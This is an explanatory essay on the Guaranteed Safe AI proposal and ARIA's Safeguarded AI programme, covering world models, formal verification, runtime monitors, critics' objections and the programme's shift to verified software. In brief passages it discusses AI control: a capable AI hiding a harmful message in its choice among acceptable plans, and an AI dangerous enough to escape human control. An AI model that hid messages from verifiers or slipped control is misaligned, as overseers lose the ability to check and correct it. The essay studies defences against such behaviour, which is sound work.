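Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way in general. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, so the world model would list each person's possible behaviours and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them.

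The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate the real system conservatively. A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more, so a proof about the model also holds for the system. Because of the qualifier "if feasible", this requirement doesn't apply where it is hardest to meet, and in those cases the proof covers only the model.

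A footnote gives a calculation for models that might be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a controller proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.001%. The formula requires ε to bound the probability of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall error rate at each step, the union bound applies instead, and for 1,000 steps at 0.1% it gives a lower bound of zero. The proof does not provide ε, which has to come from data or judgement.

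### What carries over from control engineering

Much of the proposal resembles the earlier cases. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup system and a runtime monitor, which works like the quadrotor's online test. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

These ideas are harder to apply outside a laboratory. The quadrotor's backup action was full thrust. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe, so each application needs its own backup. An AI that gives medical advice has no obvious backup once a patient has followed it.

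The specification also changes, because safety for the quadrotor was a height above the floor, but for a general assistant it might be the absence of harm. An appendix proposes that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes have values from 0 to 1, an AI recommends a treatment with an outcome of 0.5, and another treatment would have given 0.6. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. Somebody has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like collective deliberation to settle such questions. They call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

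Software is an easier case because a program is already a formal object. One of the proposal's examples is translating code from C to Rust, where the specification requires the Rust program to behave equivalently to the C program and to be free of certain vulnerabilities. Even so, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Two critics

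The online reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, names Andrew Dickson as one of its two most substantive critics. Dickson argues that any proof will concern only a severely simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof covered the landing itself or ruled out a defective transistor. He also argues that a world model needs detailed data about initial conditions, which are often unavailable, and that AI will help with modelling too late to matter. He adds that even with a valid proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether a particular machine was the one the proof described.

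Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proponents haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they list the possible dangers and analyse each one directly. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle.

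Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety. Explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best, so somebody will still deploy learned systems. And a user can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

### The reply

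The reply agrees that the weights of large models are intractable but says that the proposal does not depend on verifying them, because the verifier checks what the AI plans to do, not how it arrived at the plan. The reply also agrees that guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and it does not need complete initial data.

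The reply then limits the approach to scientifically well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. It lists power grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates. It excludes chatbots and problems that depend on the actions of particular individuals, unless those actions average out over a large population.

It also suggests designing tasks to be easier to verify. For example, a very capable AI might hide a harmful message in its choice among several acceptable plans. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, the choice can carry 10 bits. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline, so its choice can carry at most one bit.

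Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example, and it shows how much the choice of specification matters. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a synthesis machine safe, and Hatfield-Dodds says that judging whether arbitrary DNA is safe is far beyond present biology. The reply proposes testing only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover sequences that code for toxins. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, suggests something simpler in a comment under the reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else. That proof requires no model of the human body, but the board would still have to judge correctly which sequences are safe.

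### Where the arguments meet

Dickson's point about initial conditions is a strong objection to an exact simulation but a weaker one to a conservative model. The engineer still has to know a range that contains the true starting state, as she did with the car's mass. If the range is too wide, the model will allow so many outcomes that the verifier rejects every useful plan. The reply shows that a conservative model can be valid without being exact, but not that it would be narrow enough to be useful for a national power grid. The reply's example of a successful simplification, a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, has no certified error bound.

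Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves into the world model. This can still be progress if the model is easier to check than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. For a power grid, the physical laws play a similar role, but nobody has written down comparable rules for how people react to an AI's advice.

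Dalrymple and colleagues give another argument that sufficiently good models must be possible. An AI dangerous enough to escape human control would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. But a harmful plan needs only one predictable route to success, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

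A commenter under the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI when arguing that it is important. The objection fits the original paper, whose examples include household robots and a medical diagnosis agent. The reply is more consistent, since it presents the approach as a way to get useful work out of AI systems too dangerous to interact with directly, and to protect infrastructure against others. However, a verified grid controller does not stop anyone from using the same AI elsewhere without a verifier. Reducing the risk from such AI in general would also require an agreement to deploy it only behind verifiers.

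The same commenter says that runtime monitoring would be pointless with a real guarantee. The quadrotor is a counterexample, because its online test prevented crashes when the bound behind its guarantee was wrong.

The commenter also calls the proposal vaporware and asks for a demonstration. Another replies that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests.

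### ARIA's first plan

The Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to its revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

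The first of the plan's three strands was to develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed 22 theory projects in June 2026. One project extends the certificates described earlier, whose expected value must keep falling, to temporal logic. ARIA offered an £18 million grant to a single organisation for the machine-learning strand, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

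The applications strand was to test the gatekeeper in practice. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine UK teams received funding. One project, which Parker co-leads, uses probabilistic models and the PRISM model checker to analyse AI systems that automate business processes. Another, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to act together. The university says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this method. A third team, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains and has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply chain processes.

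### The change of course

ARIA announced in November 2025 that it was dropping the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the abilities that the grant was meant to develop, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools.

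Later, in a separate decision, ARIA cancelled its planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to users than a general chat interface. The October 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this plan had assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved the assumption wrong.

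Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gave a further reason in the revised thesis of May 2026. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. ARIA did not attribute the change to a failed proof or an inaccurate world model, and it dropped the machine-learning grant before work began. The decisions are therefore not evidence about whether guarantees for power grids can work, but they do mean that the programme will produce less evidence on this question than ARIA first planned.

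### Verified software first

The revised programme has two strands, tools and applications, and the applications start with cybersecurity. The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it, so the AI that wrote the proof does not have to be trustworthy. Dalrymple adds that this check is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case rather than just some.

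HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a precedent. Ammann reports that its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing formal proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI will change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems' connections once ran over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

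Dickson's objection is weaker here because much of what the proof describes is a program. The specification and the assumptions can still be wrong. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust in the result depends more on these parts, and one branch of the programme develops ways for people to examine them. Her open questions include how far the programme can rely on AI agents, which depends on how reliable and well aligned they remain.

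Physical systems remain a later goal. The thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify as one system, the arrangement Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The first cybersecurity call, in May 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified components and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from software containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Another round opened in September, and according to Innovate UK Business Connect, applicants will hear the outcome on 30 November 2026.

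In this later round, teams work in eight-week cycles and must state the threats and assumptions under which their proofs hold. A separate team then attacks each finished system. If an attack succeeds against a component with a valid proof, either an assumption was false or the specification left something out. ARIA warns that attackers can get in by other routes, which need their own layers of defence.
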